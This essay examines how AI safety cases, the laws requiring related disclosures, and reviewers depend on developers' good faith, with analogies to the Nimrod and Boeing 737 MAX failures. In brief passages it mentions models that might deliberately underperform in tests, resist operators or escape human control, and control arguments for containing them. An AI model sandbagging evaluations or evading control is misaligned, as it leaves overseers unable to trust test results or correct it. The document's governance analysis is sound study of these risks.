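# Company good faith in safety case regimes for AI

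## Safety cases and who asks for them

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Engineers have written them for decades in nuclear power, aviation, rail and offshore oil, often to get permission from a regulator or senior manager to run a plant or vehicle. Since about 2024, researchers, governments and several AI companies have proposed the same method for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The company that trains the model would normally write the case, and would also run many of the tests and choose which results to cite. Everyone who reads the case therefore depends on the company's good faith in looking hard for problems, reporting what it found and acting on it.

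*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. Companies in other industries still showed that a plant was safe by showing that it followed the design rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the wider spread of safety cases to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, after which critics complained that rule-following gave companies little reason to examine their own hazards as a whole. The British offshore oil industry adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha platform disaster of 1988. Most practitioners think safety cases work, but there is little hard evidence, as Buhl and colleagues concede, and some safety engineers have long argued that the documents create false assurance.

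### The four parts

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. A developer that wants to release a model might claim, for instance, that the model cannot give serious help with a cyberattack.

The scope specifies the model and setting that the claim covers, for example this version with these safeguards, open to anyone with a free online account for the next twelve months. It should include an allowance for improvement, since users often get more out of a model after release than its developer did before. If the model improves by more than the allowance, the case lapses and the developer has to write a new one. The objective defines "safe enough". Buhl and colleagues, in a sketch covering catastrophic risks in general, treat a risk as unacceptable if the yearly chance of an event with a thousand or more deaths reaches one in ten million. A cyber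 case could start with a looser objective, for instance that the model does not make an unskilled attacker noticeably more likely to break into a power company.

The argument breaks that objective into smaller claims that together imply it. The first is that serious attacks require certain skills, such as finding unknown flaws in software and moving through a network without setting off alarms. The second is that a model without those skills cannot give serious help, and the third is that this model lacks them. Each claim has its own supporting evidence: expert interviews on which skills matter, results from hacking tests and the scripts that produced them, a report from outside testers who tried to get the model to do worse, and a forecast to support the twelve-month allowance.

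Developers can easily skimp on the argument, because test results look persuasive without one. Feakins and colleagues, who come from the safety engineering tradition, point to a published template for this kind of cyber case in which the claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests on evidence with no argument connecting the two. But a model that fails a hacking test has only failed that test, with that prompting. Concluding that it cannot carry out such an attack takes further reasoning about whether the testers tried hard enough and whether the test resembles a real attack.

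This approach, known in the literature as an inability argument, also stops working once a model passes the tests. The developer must then argue that safeguards would stop the model from doing harm (control), that the model reliably does not try to do harm (trustworthiness), or that other AI systems have judged it safe (deference). Buhl and colleagues judged in 2024 that none of these three arguments had well-established methods.

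Two conventions distinguish a safety case from a file of test results. First, the reader assumes the system is unsafe unless the argument convincingly shows otherwise. Second, the conclusion must be about the outcome rather than the process, because a developer could truthfully say "We ran state-of-the-art tests" about a dangerous model.

### From author to decision-maker

*How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, an article by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues for the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a review process with three roles. A writer sends the safety case to a red team, whose job is to attack it. The red team either returns it with objections or passes it to a decision-maker, who can also send it back. Inside a company, the three roles might fall to a dedicated safety case team, a separate review team and the senior leadership. An outside reviewer might be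 an auditor or a regulator, and a regulator may act as both red team and decision-maker.

The reviewer judges whether the smaller claims, if true, together show that the objective is met, and whether the evidence supports each claim. Buhl and colleagues also want reviewers to verify selected pieces of evidence, for instance by rerunning some of the tests. Because this checks only part of the evidence, even a conscientious reviewer takes most of it as the developer reports it, and the decision-maker relies on the reviewer in turn.

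In older industries, engineers begin the safety case while they are still designing the system and maintain it until they scrap the system. Feakins and colleagues argue that AI safety cases have mostly lost this practice. They write that an aircraft engine is safe to fly because of choices its engineers made throughout its design, not because it didn't crash in a test, whereas AI safety cases tend to argue from what a finished model did not do in tests just before release. The criticism is fair for much of the AI literature, but less so for Buhl and colleagues, who recommend sketching the case during training and updating it after release, for example when someone finds a new way around the safeguards. The timing also matters for honesty, because a company that starts writing after the model is finished and the launch date is set has a strong incentive to conclude that the model is safe.

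### Safety frameworks and risk reports

Developers also publish safety frameworks, which are easy to mistake for safety cases. A safety framework is a developer's policy for assessing and reducing severe risks from all of its frontier models, while a safety case covers one system in one setting. The framework typically lists the dangerous capabilities the company will test for, the thresholds at which it will add protections, and what those protections might be.

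A company can base its safety case on its own framework, for example by arguing that a model stays below every threshold in it. The company must then justify the thresholds. If the framework requires extra safeguards once a model can break into a well-defended network unaided, the company must explain why a model that falls just short of that is safe enough to release publicly. Complying with its own policy does not show this, because the policy may be too lax.

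A risk report is a developer's published account of the risks it sees in its models, and it need not conclude that they are safe. In the cyber example, a risk report could list the hacking tasks the model solved, call the risk moderate, admit some doubts about the tests and stop there. A safety case built on the same results fails unless it shows that the model is safe enough. A risk report is therefore easier to write candidly, because the developer doesn't have to reach a reassuring conclusion. Critics also have less to hold the company to, because a report without a conclusion has no central claim to refute.

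### The range of regimes

Safety cases can constrain a company to different degrees. In the weakest arrangement, a developer writes them only for its own managers. It may also choose to publish them. A law can require it to publish them or give them to a regulator, without giving anyone the power to block a release because of what they contain. Buhl and colleagues see this third arrangement as a possible interim stage, in which officials learn to read safety cases before they gain powers to act on them. In the strictest arrangement, a regulator must approve the case before the company may proceed, as with nuclear plants, petrochemical sites and railways.

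Regulators like safety cases partly because they are flexible. A rule that prescribes particular tests for AI models may be out of date before it takes effect, whereas a duty to show that a model is safe enough leaves the developer free to use whatever methods suit that model. Regulators also like that safety cases shift the burden of proof from officials, who have to work out what makes a system safe under detailed rules, to the developer, which has more money, more expertise and earlier access to the model. Buhl and colleagues conclude that these conditions favour safety cases for frontier AI, particularly while only a handful of well-funded companies would have to write them.

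Safety cases can be long, technical and partly secret, so outsiders struggle to tell whether a regulator reviewed one properly. Reviewers also rely on judgement, so they may sometimes accept a poor case. The developer knows more about its system than anyone else, which makes it efficient for the developer to write the case but hard for others to see what it left out.

None of the main AI arrangements is at the strict end of this range, and only one comes close to requiring a safety case.

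| Arrangement | What the developer produces | Place on the range | Full safety case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (2024) | A safety framework | Voluntary publication | No |
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | A framework, plus summaries of risk assessments for each new model | Compulsory disclosure, no approval | No |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Nearly the same as California | Compulsory disclosure, no approval | No |
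| Illinois's SB 315 (from January 2027; framework and audit from 2028) | The same, plus a yearly independent audit | Compulsory disclosure, no approval | No |
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | A report to the regulator justifying why the model's risks are acceptable | Disclosure to the regulator, no approval; signing is voluntary | Nearly |

In the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies pledged to publish safety frameworks before the next summit in 2025. Buhl and colleagues count 16 companies that made this promise, and others joined later. The promise concerns company policy, so a signatory can keep it without arguing that a particular model is safe.

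The American statutes turn a similar promise into a duty. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the core of SB 53, requires a large developer to publish a framework and follow it. With each new model, the developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. Of the four parts, this provides some evidence in summary form and a set of thresholds that the developer chose itself. The argument is missing, because the section requires a developer to justify material changes to its framework but does not require it to justify the original framework or explain why a model that satisfies the framework is safe enough.

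New York has copied most of this wording. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California's law uses the word "approaches". Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the original RAISE Act instead required a "safety and security protocol". That protocol had to specify protections against critical harm and describe testing procedures, but it did not have to include an argument that a given model is safe.

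The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) adds an outside auditor, who reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and assesses its internal controls. A developer with undemanding thresholds could therefore receive a clean audit. Illinois also forbids large developers to operate a frontier model in the state unless they have a current disclosure statement on file and have paid a fee. This is closer to registration than to approval, since no official has to find the model safe.

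The European text goes further. Companies that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI) agree to prepare a report for the EU's AI Office before they put a model on the market. The report must contain a "detailed justification" of why the model's systemic risks, the Code's term for large-scale harms from the most advanced models, are acceptable. All four parts of a safety case are recognisable in it:

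- for scope, a description of the model and its expected use, and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold;
- for objectives, measurable risk tiers with a safety margin;
- for arguments, the justification itself, together with reasons why the tiers are the right ones, which the signatory sets out in its framework;
- for evidence, all relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

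The Code does not specify how to break the justification down into claims, so a signatory could probably satisfy it with a looser essay than a safety engineer would accept. The signatory also decides for itself whether the risks are acceptable, and these provisions do not require the AI Office's consent before release. Signing is optional, but the duties behind the Code are law. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, signatories are presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act, while companies that do not sign must prove compliance some other way.

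### An unfinished method

Legislators may have asked for less than a full safety case because nobody yet knew how to write one for the systems that worried them most. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, acknowledged this in *Safety cases at AISI*, which set out its early programme in 2024. It said that existing models were too weak to escape human control permanently, so capability tests were enough to rule out that risk. For much more advanced models, it said, any safety case would have to assume the results of experiments that no one had run.

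The institute therefore planned to produce sketches. A sketch details the argument and evidence for one safety method, such as containing a model that might resist its operators, with guesses where necessary, so that other researchers can find flaws early. The institute's partners included two frontier AI companies, the Centre for the Governance of AI, and the research groups Apollo Research and Redwood Research. Safety cases were already more firmly established in some developers' policies than in any of the laws above. Google DeepMind's framework listed a safety case with red-team validation among its protections, and Anthropic's policy outlined "affirmative cases" for more capable models.

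In their later article for the institute, Buhl and colleagues still held that no one could write a full and correct safety case for a frontier system. The open problems included how to word the top-level claim, how to quantify confidence in an argument, and whether future models might deliberately underperform in tests. In their 2024 paper, Buhl, Sett and colleagues advised decision-makers not to rely on safety cases while the methods are immature, but they also held that a developer should not release a sufficiently advanced system if nobody can make an adequate case for it. A regulator who took the second point literally would halt launches, which may be another reason legislators have preferred frameworks and summaries.

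The institute also expected much of the evidence to be negative, meaning that a capable team tried to break the safeguards and failed. Such a failure means little by itself, since a weak or half-hearted team would have failed too. The safety case therefore also needs an argument that the team was skilled and had a real incentive to succeed. Where the developer hired the team and set the terms of its work, that argument is about the developer's own conduct.

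## What good faith means and why a safety case depends on it

Judging a developer's conduct takes a standard. For a safety case, good faith comes down to four duties. The developer should:

- believe what it writes, with about as much confidence as the document expresses;
- search diligently for evidence that its conclusion is wrong;
- disclose what it finds, including the results that hurt its case;
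- act on the outcome, which means delaying or changing the release if the case fails.

It is harder to determine what a company believes than what a person believes, because different people run the tests, write the safety case and approve the launch. Suppose a tester finds that a model can break into a well-defended network and tells her manager, who keeps it to himself. A colleague then sincerely writes in the safety case that the model cannot do this. Nobody who signed the document lied, but the company still failed to disclose evidence that one of its managers had. The duties have to bind the company as a whole, because otherwise it could meet them by keeping the people who write the case uninformed.

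Good faith is different from competence. A team can use the best methods it knows and still miss a way of prompting the model that a hobbyist finds a week after launch. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) says developers have "inevitable blindspots" about their own systems, and recommends using outsiders whose explicit goal is to find flaws in the reasoning. The distinction is less clear for the duty to search, because diligence depends on what the company could have done with its money, staff and knowledge. A week of testing may be diligent for a start-up with ten employees. If a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars tests for a week, knows that its staff do not understand industrial control systems and hires nobody who does, it has probably chosen not to find out about the risks in that area.

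A company can obey the law without acting in good faith. California's SB 53 lets developers choose their own risk thresholds, so a company could comply fully after setting thresholds it expects no model to reach. Another company might break the law by filing an honest document a week late, even though it acted in good faith. Statutes also use "good faith" more narrowly, as SB 53 does when it excuses a false statement that a developer made reasonably and in good faith.

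### Five invented cases, from mild to grave

A developer might have to argue that its new model gives no serious help with cyberattacks. In the mildest case, everyone involved believes the argument. The model fails nearly all the hacking tests but gets alarmingly far in two runs. The testers suspect a bug in the test environment, find one, and throw out both runs. They never look for bugs in the runs that the model failed, although a broken environment can also make a capable model look weak. This is sincere self-deception. The team neglected the duty to search, since it checked only the results it disliked, and questioning would not catch anyone in a lie.

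A company that chooses a convenient scope is usually more aware of what it is doing. For example, a safety case might cover a model only as used in the company's chat product, where it cannot run code, while the company plans to sell a version that can a month later, with a short addendum to the same case. Every sentence in the case is true of the chat product. A narrow scope can also be honest, and Buhl and colleagues expect that developers of more capable models may have to write cases for particular applications instead of for general release. One test is whether the company would have chosen the same scope if it had expected good results outside it.

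Outsiders can rarely answer that question, but they can ask the company for its reasons. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, points out that Anthropic's first risk report runs to 104 pages but omits some risks the commentator expected to find. It proposes a section headed "Risks Not Considered", in which the company would explain each omission, sometimes in a sentence or two. This would take the company very little effort, and critics could then dispute the stated reasons.

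Selective reporting is worse because the developer has evidence that any reader would want. For example, a developer might run five versions of a hacking test, find that the model shows dangerous skill in four of them, and cite only the fifth in its safety case, all without stating anything false.

A company can also make a plainly false statement, such as writing that outside testers had six weeks with the full model when they had three days with a filtered version. This is more dishonest than anything described above, but it is also easier to catch, since one email to the testers would expose it. More serious departures from good faith can therefore be easier to detect, and a regime that punishes only provable lies will leave most of the subtler ones unpunished.

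In the last scenario, the company ignores a failed safety case. Its own red team concludes that the argument does not hold, and the executives read that conclusion but release the model on the planned date anyway. The company has neglected its duty to act and knowingly exposed the public to a risk it could not justify. It is debatable whether this is worse than lying, because a company that publishes its failed case and announces that it is going ahead at least gives others a chance to object. If the company also hides the failure, it has neglected its duty to disclose as well, and there is little doubt that this is worse than lying alone.

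### Why readers have to rely on the developer

The argument that safety cases depend on good faith has four premises:

1. The developer knows more about the system than the reviewer does.
2. The developer chooses the claims, the scope and the tests.
3. The reviewer sees mainly what the developer shows.
4. The developer gains from release.

If all four premises hold, a dishonest developer has the means and the motive to write a persuasive safety case for an unsafe model, and a reviewer may be unable to tell it from an honest one by reading it. The safety case can then raise the reviewer's confidence only as far as the reviewer trusts the developer about whatever nobody checked. This argument doesn't assume that developers are dishonest. Each premise is open to objection, and the objections show where a safety case could depend less on good faith.

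The developer's advantage in knowledge is partly tacit, according to Buhl and colleagues, so the company may struggle to convey what it knows even when the law requires it to share. Its main advantage is knowledge of its own conduct, such as how many tests it ran, which ones it dropped and what an engineer said at the launch meeting. Its advantage in understanding the model is more limited. Buhl and colleagues say that developers don't understand their models' inner workings very well either, and an outside specialist in cyberattacks may interpret a set of hacking results better than the people who produced them, though the specialist may not know that other results exist.

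The premise about choice holds because there are often many ways to argue for the same objective in a safety case, and the developer picks one. A regulator could take away much of that choice by setting the objectives itself, publishing the forms of argument it will accept, or replacing safety cases with fixed rules. Buhl and colleagues compare safety cases with rules, and several of their points bear on honesty.

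| | Fixed rules | Safety cases |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming | Companies can exploit loopholes and gaps | Inadequate cases may pass, because review is subjective |
| Undue influence | Industry can lobby while officials write the rules | Officials have room for favours in individual reviews, and may lean on industry for expertise |
| Incentive to improve | Weak beyond what the rules require | Stronger, since developers can use new methods if they can justify them |
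| Consistency | High, because compliance is fairly clear-cut | Lower, because much turns on the reviewer's judgement |
| Work for the regulator | Heavy when writing and updating the rules | Heavy when reviewing each case |

Buhl and colleagues leave open which approach would be easier to game for companies that want to get round the purpose of a regulation. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) warn that specific rules encourage a box-ticking attitude. They would start with broad principles and close oversight, then add rules as knowledge improves. They assume that developers' incentives diverge from the public interest and that regulators have limited expertise and access, but also that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. They accept that anyone who doubts such assumptions might prefer more rules from the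 start.

Suppose a rule requires a model to score below 20% on a named hacking test. A developer could train the model to do badly on that test while leaving the underlying skill intact, but outsiders could at least read the rule, rerun the test and object that it measures the wrong thing. With a safety case, the developer could pick the most flattering of six possible arguments, and outsiders might never learn about the other five. Rules therefore seem harder to game unnoticed where people already know what a good test looks like. They still depend on honesty, because the developer will often run the test and report the score itself. Buhl and colleagues suggest using rules for the better-understood risks and safety cases for the rest.

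Giving reviewers more access is the usual answer to the claim that they see mainly what the developer shows them. A regulator could have legal powers to demand documents, and reviewers could test the model themselves. Ryan Greenblatt goes further in Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, writing that ideally an independent team would work inside the company, with a full employee's access but outside the management chain, and would write the assessment itself. That would greatly weaken the claim. He also notes that staff who know an outsider will write up bad news may stop sharing it internally, and the company then learns less about its own risks. Even without that effect, a reviewer with broad access has to know what to ask for, and only the company's staff know about the strange result mentioned once in a chat message.

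That leaves the gain from release. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, surveyed 76 experts, several of whom thought that companies' internal assessments might lean towards deployment because of conflicts of interest. But companies also gain from being safe. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, list three such incentives:

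- A good safety record attracts staff and customers, and an accident would damage the company's name.
- Safety research can help a company comply with regulation.
- Some safety research makes models more useful. Training models on people's ratings of their answers, for example, began as a safety technique and also made them more helpful.

These incentives encourage safety research more than candour. A suppressed test result hurts a company's reputation only if it gets out, but the company earns revenue from an early launch either way. Delaney and colleagues left the values of founders and staff out of their analysis, partly because companies may become more driven by profit as more money is at stake.

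A regime can do the most to change the premises about choice and access. A developer will always know its own history better than anyone else and will always have commercial reasons to release the model.

### What a reported pass is worth

A calculation shows how much a developer can gain by choosing what to report. Suppose a system is 80% likely to be safe before any testing, and a test passes safe systems 95% of the time and unsafe ones 10% of the time. Out of 1,000 such systems, 800 are safe and 760 of those pass. Of the 200 unsafe ones, 20 pass. In total 780 systems pass, 20 of them unsafe, so a reviewer who sees a pass can put the chance that the system is unsafe at 2.6%, down from 20% before the test.

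Now suppose the developer runs five versions of the test and reports only a pass. Assume that the versions are independent, so an unsafe system has a 10% chance of passing each one. The probability that it fails all five is 0.9^5, or about 59%. The other 41% of unsafe systems, about 82 of the 200, pass at least once, as do practically all of the 800 safe systems. Of the roughly 882 systems with a pass to report, about 9.3% are unsafe. The reviewer, who knows of only one test, still puts the chance that the system is unsafe at 2.6%.

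After twenty versions, the chance that a system with a reported pass is unsafe rises to 18%. The reviewer started at 20%, so the reported pass provides almost no evidence of safety.

The 9.3% is the estimate a reviewer should hold after learning that the developer ran five versions and would report any pass. The developer has all five results, so it can make a much more accurate estimate.

| Passes out of five | Chance that the system is unsafe |
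|---|---|
| 5 | About 3 in a million |
| 4 | 0.06% |
| 3 | 8.6% |
| 2 | 94% |
| 1 | 99.96% |

Of the 82 unsafe systems that earned a reported pass, about 80 passed only one or two of the five versions. When the reviewer approved those systems, their developers already had results showing that they were almost certainly unsafe. Honest disclosure would have stopped those releases. It would also have helped safe systems, most of which pass all five versions and deserve far more confidence than a single pass can justify.

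Suspicion can also hurt honest developers. If a reviewer thinks a developer is equally likely to have run one test or five, the reviewer should still see a 6.1% chance that the system is unsafe after a reported pass. If the regulator's limit is 5%, an honest company that ran one test and passed it would not be approved, because of what other companies might have done. Honest developers therefore have a commercial reason to want proof of how many tests everyone ran.

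Real tests are less independent than these. A model that shows dangerous skill in one hacking test will probably show it in a similar one, so it is harder to find a version of the test that an unsafe system passes. But a real safety case also depends on many claims. Barrett and colleagues studied a fragment of a cyber safety case with seven components, all of which had to hold, and calculated that 95% confidence in the whole fragment required 99.3% confidence in each component. If one component warranted only 90.7% confidence, as in the selective reporting example above, the fragment would warrant only about 87%.

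### Whether writing the case biases its authors

A developer that drops four bad results may honestly think that the tests were poorly designed. Greenblatt worries that safety cases encourage this thinking. He argues that writing one puts researchers "in the frame of trying to argue why a model is safe". He thinks this is worse when researchers are under pressure to make the company look good and when the company would go ahead without a good case anyway, as he expects it would. He would rather have companies publish risk reports that set out the strongest arguments on both sides. The report could include a safety case, along with criticism of it.

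Safety engineers have argued for years about confirmation bias in safety cases. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) recounts an objection from Nancy Leveson, a prominent critic of the method, that people who presume a system is safe look for supporting evidence and tend to ignore the rest. In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, Hobbs (2015) goes further, saying researchers have shown that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case free of this bias. Even Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who dismiss some other criticisms of safety cases as resting on false premises, call this one credible.

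The best experimental evidence comes from student debating. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) studied 473 debaters at four international competitions, where organisers assign sides at random and allow 15 minutes to prepare. Just before each debate, the researchers asked debaters how likely certain factual statements were to be true, how often their side would win the same debate in other rooms, and how they would split money between two charities. They paid for accurate answers to the first two questions. Those answers tended to favour the debaters' assigned side by about a quarter of a standard deviation, while their donations shifted only weakly towards it.

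Hearing the other side for an hour did not remove the effect, and paying ten times as much for accuracy made no statistically significant difference. Experienced debaters were less biased about facts but just as overconfident about their side. This was partly because people had put more work into finding arguments for their own side and then failed to allow for that. The same could easily happen to a safety team that spends three months collecting reasons for a release and a few days collecting reasons against it.

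The parallel is limited because the organisers choose motions with good arguments on both sides, whereas the evidence about a model may be lopsided enough to overwhelm a modest bias. The effect was also only about a fifth as large as the average in earlier laboratory studies. On the other hand, people who write safety cases work on them for much longer than 15 minutes, and their employer's revenue may depend on the conclusion. The experiment makes it likely that arguing for safety shifts honest people's beliefs a little, but it doesn't show how often the shift would change a release decision.

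Joshua Clymer, who led one of the first papers on AI safety cases, expects most of their value to come from clearer thinking by researchers. His example is a fault too rare to appear in tests but common enough to appear once millions of people use the model. A team that only runs tests may never think about such a fault, but it would run into the problem as soon as it had to write down why its test results justify release. Clymer still agrees with Greenblatt that risk reports are the better thing to ask of companies in the near term, because they take less work and are, in his view, more politically realistic. Both men could be right about the psychology, since writing an argument can show its author a gap and still leave the author too relaxed about it.

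Feakins and colleagues answer Greenblatt from an engineering perspective. They think he has identified a real fault, which their field calls "paper safety", but they blame it on the habit of writing the safety case after the system is finished. Starting earlier should help, because engineers can then respond to a doubt by changing the design, not just by delaying the launch. This doesn't fully answer Greenblatt, since an engineer who argues from the first day that the system is safe is still arguing for one side.

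Other remedies work on the bias directly. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff found in *Creating Convergence* that people on opposite sides of a mock legal dispute became less biased, and settled more easily, after they wrote down the weaknesses of their own case. But Mondaq's *Do lawyers experience unconscious bias in evaluating client positions* reports one scholar's conclusion that practising lawyers' bias is resistant to such interventions.

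Hawkins builds a similar exercise into writing the safety case. In his example, the writers want to claim that an insulin pump is adequately safe for routine use. They break the claim down by hazard, such as a dose that pushes blood sugar too low, and treat each step as a proposal. Before going a level deeper, they must look for reasons the step might be wrong and deal with them. Independent reviewers then examine the result.

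Buhl and colleagues suggest that a regulator might also receive an opposing "risk case" from a third party alongside the developer's safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that British defence authorities reviewed risk cases and rejected them, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, not accompany them. That history is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that a second document by a different author would fail to reduce bias.

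One reader of Greenblatt's article doubted that calling the document a risk report instead of a safety case would change much, because researchers who would leave an extreme danger out of one would probably leave it out of the other. Greenblatt admits that companies may play down the dangers in a risk report too. He takes more seriously the objection that risk reports lift the burden of proof from companies. If evidence is scarce and companies can avoid looking for it, a weak safety case suggests that they should stop, while a thin risk report suggests that nobody has found a problem. He replies that companies would write bad safety cases, and that poor quality alone would not provoke strong action.

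He may be right about the politics, but his proposal depends heavily on the duty to search, because a developer that doesn't search can truthfully report that it found nothing. In a safety case, failing to search leaves a visible gap in the argument, provided that a competent reviewer reads it.

### Box-ticking and confidentiality

Uuk and colleagues asked experts about 27 ways to reduce large-scale risks from AI, one of which was sharing safety cases with a regulator. Multiple respondents thought this could improve transparency and accountability. Several expected it to work better for concrete dangers, such as biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure, than for diffuse ones, such as harm to democracy. Sharing safety cases did not make the final list of eight priority measures, which included audits by outsiders before release and protection for whistleblowers.

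The surveyed experts' doubts were largely about good faith. Some feared that safety cases would become a "box-checking exercise" unless companies had incentives to evaluate their models thoroughly. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a similar "paperwork culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it safe. Several experts also feared that companies would abuse an exception for "proprietary information" to avoid full disclosure. A couple suggested combining safety cases with outside audits or red-teaming.

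The survey can't establish how widespread these fears are. Only a quarter of the 303 people invited took part, and 8% of those who did worked in industry. The summaries of written comments use "some" and "several" instead of numbers. The published list of measures also gives "sharing safety cases" the same description as a separate measure on how companies make decisions, so respondents who saw that wording may have rated something else. Still, some experts raised box-ticking and secrecy even though respondents were asked to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out properly and that a capable regulator supervised them.

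Confidentiality is a hard problem because companies have legitimate secrets. A full account of how testers got past a model's safeguards would help attackers, and details of training would help competitors. Greenblatt proposes that each company publish a policy on what it will redact, and flag any redaction that hides information important for judging the risk. Independent reviewers would read the unredacted text and say publicly whether the company followed its policy and whether the redactions removed key evidence. This would make it much harder for companies to use commercial secrecy as an excuse. But reviewers can check only the evidence that somebody wrote down, and a company that expects such a review has a reason to write down less.

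## Weak and misleading safety cases in aviation and offshore oil

Companies in aviation and offshore oil have vouched for the safety of their own equipment for decades, and some did it badly. A British military aircraft caught fire in 2006 after three organisations produced a careless safety case for it. Boeing employees misled an American regulator about the 737 MAX, and two of the planes then crashed. The offshore oil industry had no safety cases when the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988. Britain introduced them afterwards and let inspectors reject them.

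### The Nimrod

The Nimrod was a patrol aircraft that the Royal Air Force had flown since 1969. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably escaped and reached a very hot air pipe. According to *RAF Nimrod air crash investigation delivers devastating verdict*, the pipe's position was a design fault dating from 1969, and the RAF made it more dangerous by adding equipment for refuelling in flight.

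The Nimrod's safety case should have identified the danger. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*, BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team drew up the case, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books. Its conclusion was that the Nimrod was acceptably safe to fly.

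The defence secretary then asked a barrister, Charles Haddon-Cave, to investigate. In his 2009 review, Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems had listed the aircraft's hazards but left about 40% of them "open" (not fully dealt with) and about 30% "unclassified" (not rated). The hot pipe was on the list, but the assessors wrongly rated the fire risk as tolerable.

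Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who already believed it was safe treated the safety case as paperwork. The flying record was weaker evidence of safety than it looks. A fleet with a 3% chance each year of losing an aircraft to a particular kind of fire still has about a 40% chance (0.97^30) of going 30 years without such a loss. The Nimrod had also changed during those years, so its early record was weaker evidence about the later aircraft's safety.

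Of the four duties of good faith, the people involved most clearly failed in the duty to search. They seem to have believed their conclusion, so they didn't look hard. Haddon-Cave also found a failure to disclose. At a meeting in August 2004 to sign off the work, BAE Systems deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards it had left open. This succeeded because others were careless. QinetiQ supported the sign-off without having read BAE Systems' reports, and the ministry's team accepted work that it had not properly checked.

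None of these checks caught the failure. In November 2004, a hot-air pipe burst on another Nimrod while the safety case was still unfinished, and the people responsible missed that warning too. The full story came out only after XV230 was lost. Haddon-Cave's terms of reference, given in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, let him examine the safety case itself, earlier incidents and how the ministry compiled safety cases in general. Some of his staff were on loan from the ministry, but according to the London Review of Books, his independence is beyond doubt, since he named the people he held responsible.

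### What Boeing told the regulator

Boeing sent the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) safety assessments of the 737 MAX's systems, and the FAA had to certify the aircraft before airlines could use it. American regulators do not ask aircraft makers for a document called a safety case, but the FAA depended on Boeing's honesty much as other regulators depend on the honesty of companies that submit safety cases.

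The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they changed how the aircraft handled. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. Faulty sensor readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total. Fortune (2024) reports that the Ethiopian pilots, unlike the Lion Air crew, knew about the software but still could not control the aircraft.

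Part of this was bad engineering judgement. Boeing's hazard assessment rated a false activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", a fairly low category that requires the chance of failure to be below one in 100,000. The Daily Herald explains that because of this rating, Boeing skipped two more detailed analyses and could design MCAS around one sensor. An honest team could have made that mistake, but Boeing's staff had information that should have made them reconsider. The table draws on the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

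| When | What happened at Boeing | What reached the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false activation, and found the result "catastrophic" | Nothing, as far as the committee could find |
| 2013 | Staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an older system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and training | No sign that anyone passed on the plan |
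| March 2016 | Managers approved a redesign that made MCAS more powerful at low speed | The officials who let Boeing drop MCAS from the pilots' manual hours later did not know of the redesign until after the first crash |
| 2016 | An employee raised concerns about repeated activation and faulty sensor data | The employee did not tell the FAA |
| 2017–2018 | Boeing delivered aircraft knowing that a warning about disagreeing sensors did not work on most of them | An employee with duties to the FAA knew and did not report it |

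Several of the employees who kept quiet were "authorized representatives", staff whom the FAA lets large manufacturers appoint to check on its behalf that designs comply with its rules. Boeing still pays its representatives. One of them had agreed to the 2013 plan, and four knew about the simulator result. In a 2016 Boeing survey of these representatives, 39% of those who responded reported "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

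Democratic staff wrote the committee's report in harsh language, but they had an estimated 600,000 pages of records. The OIG, the Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, also concluded that the delegation system did not make Boeing's representatives independent enough. It found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, even though both sides had followed the established certification process. Boeing often broke no rule when it withheld information. For example, it had no legal duty to share the simulator result, although official guidance assumed that pilots would react within four seconds.

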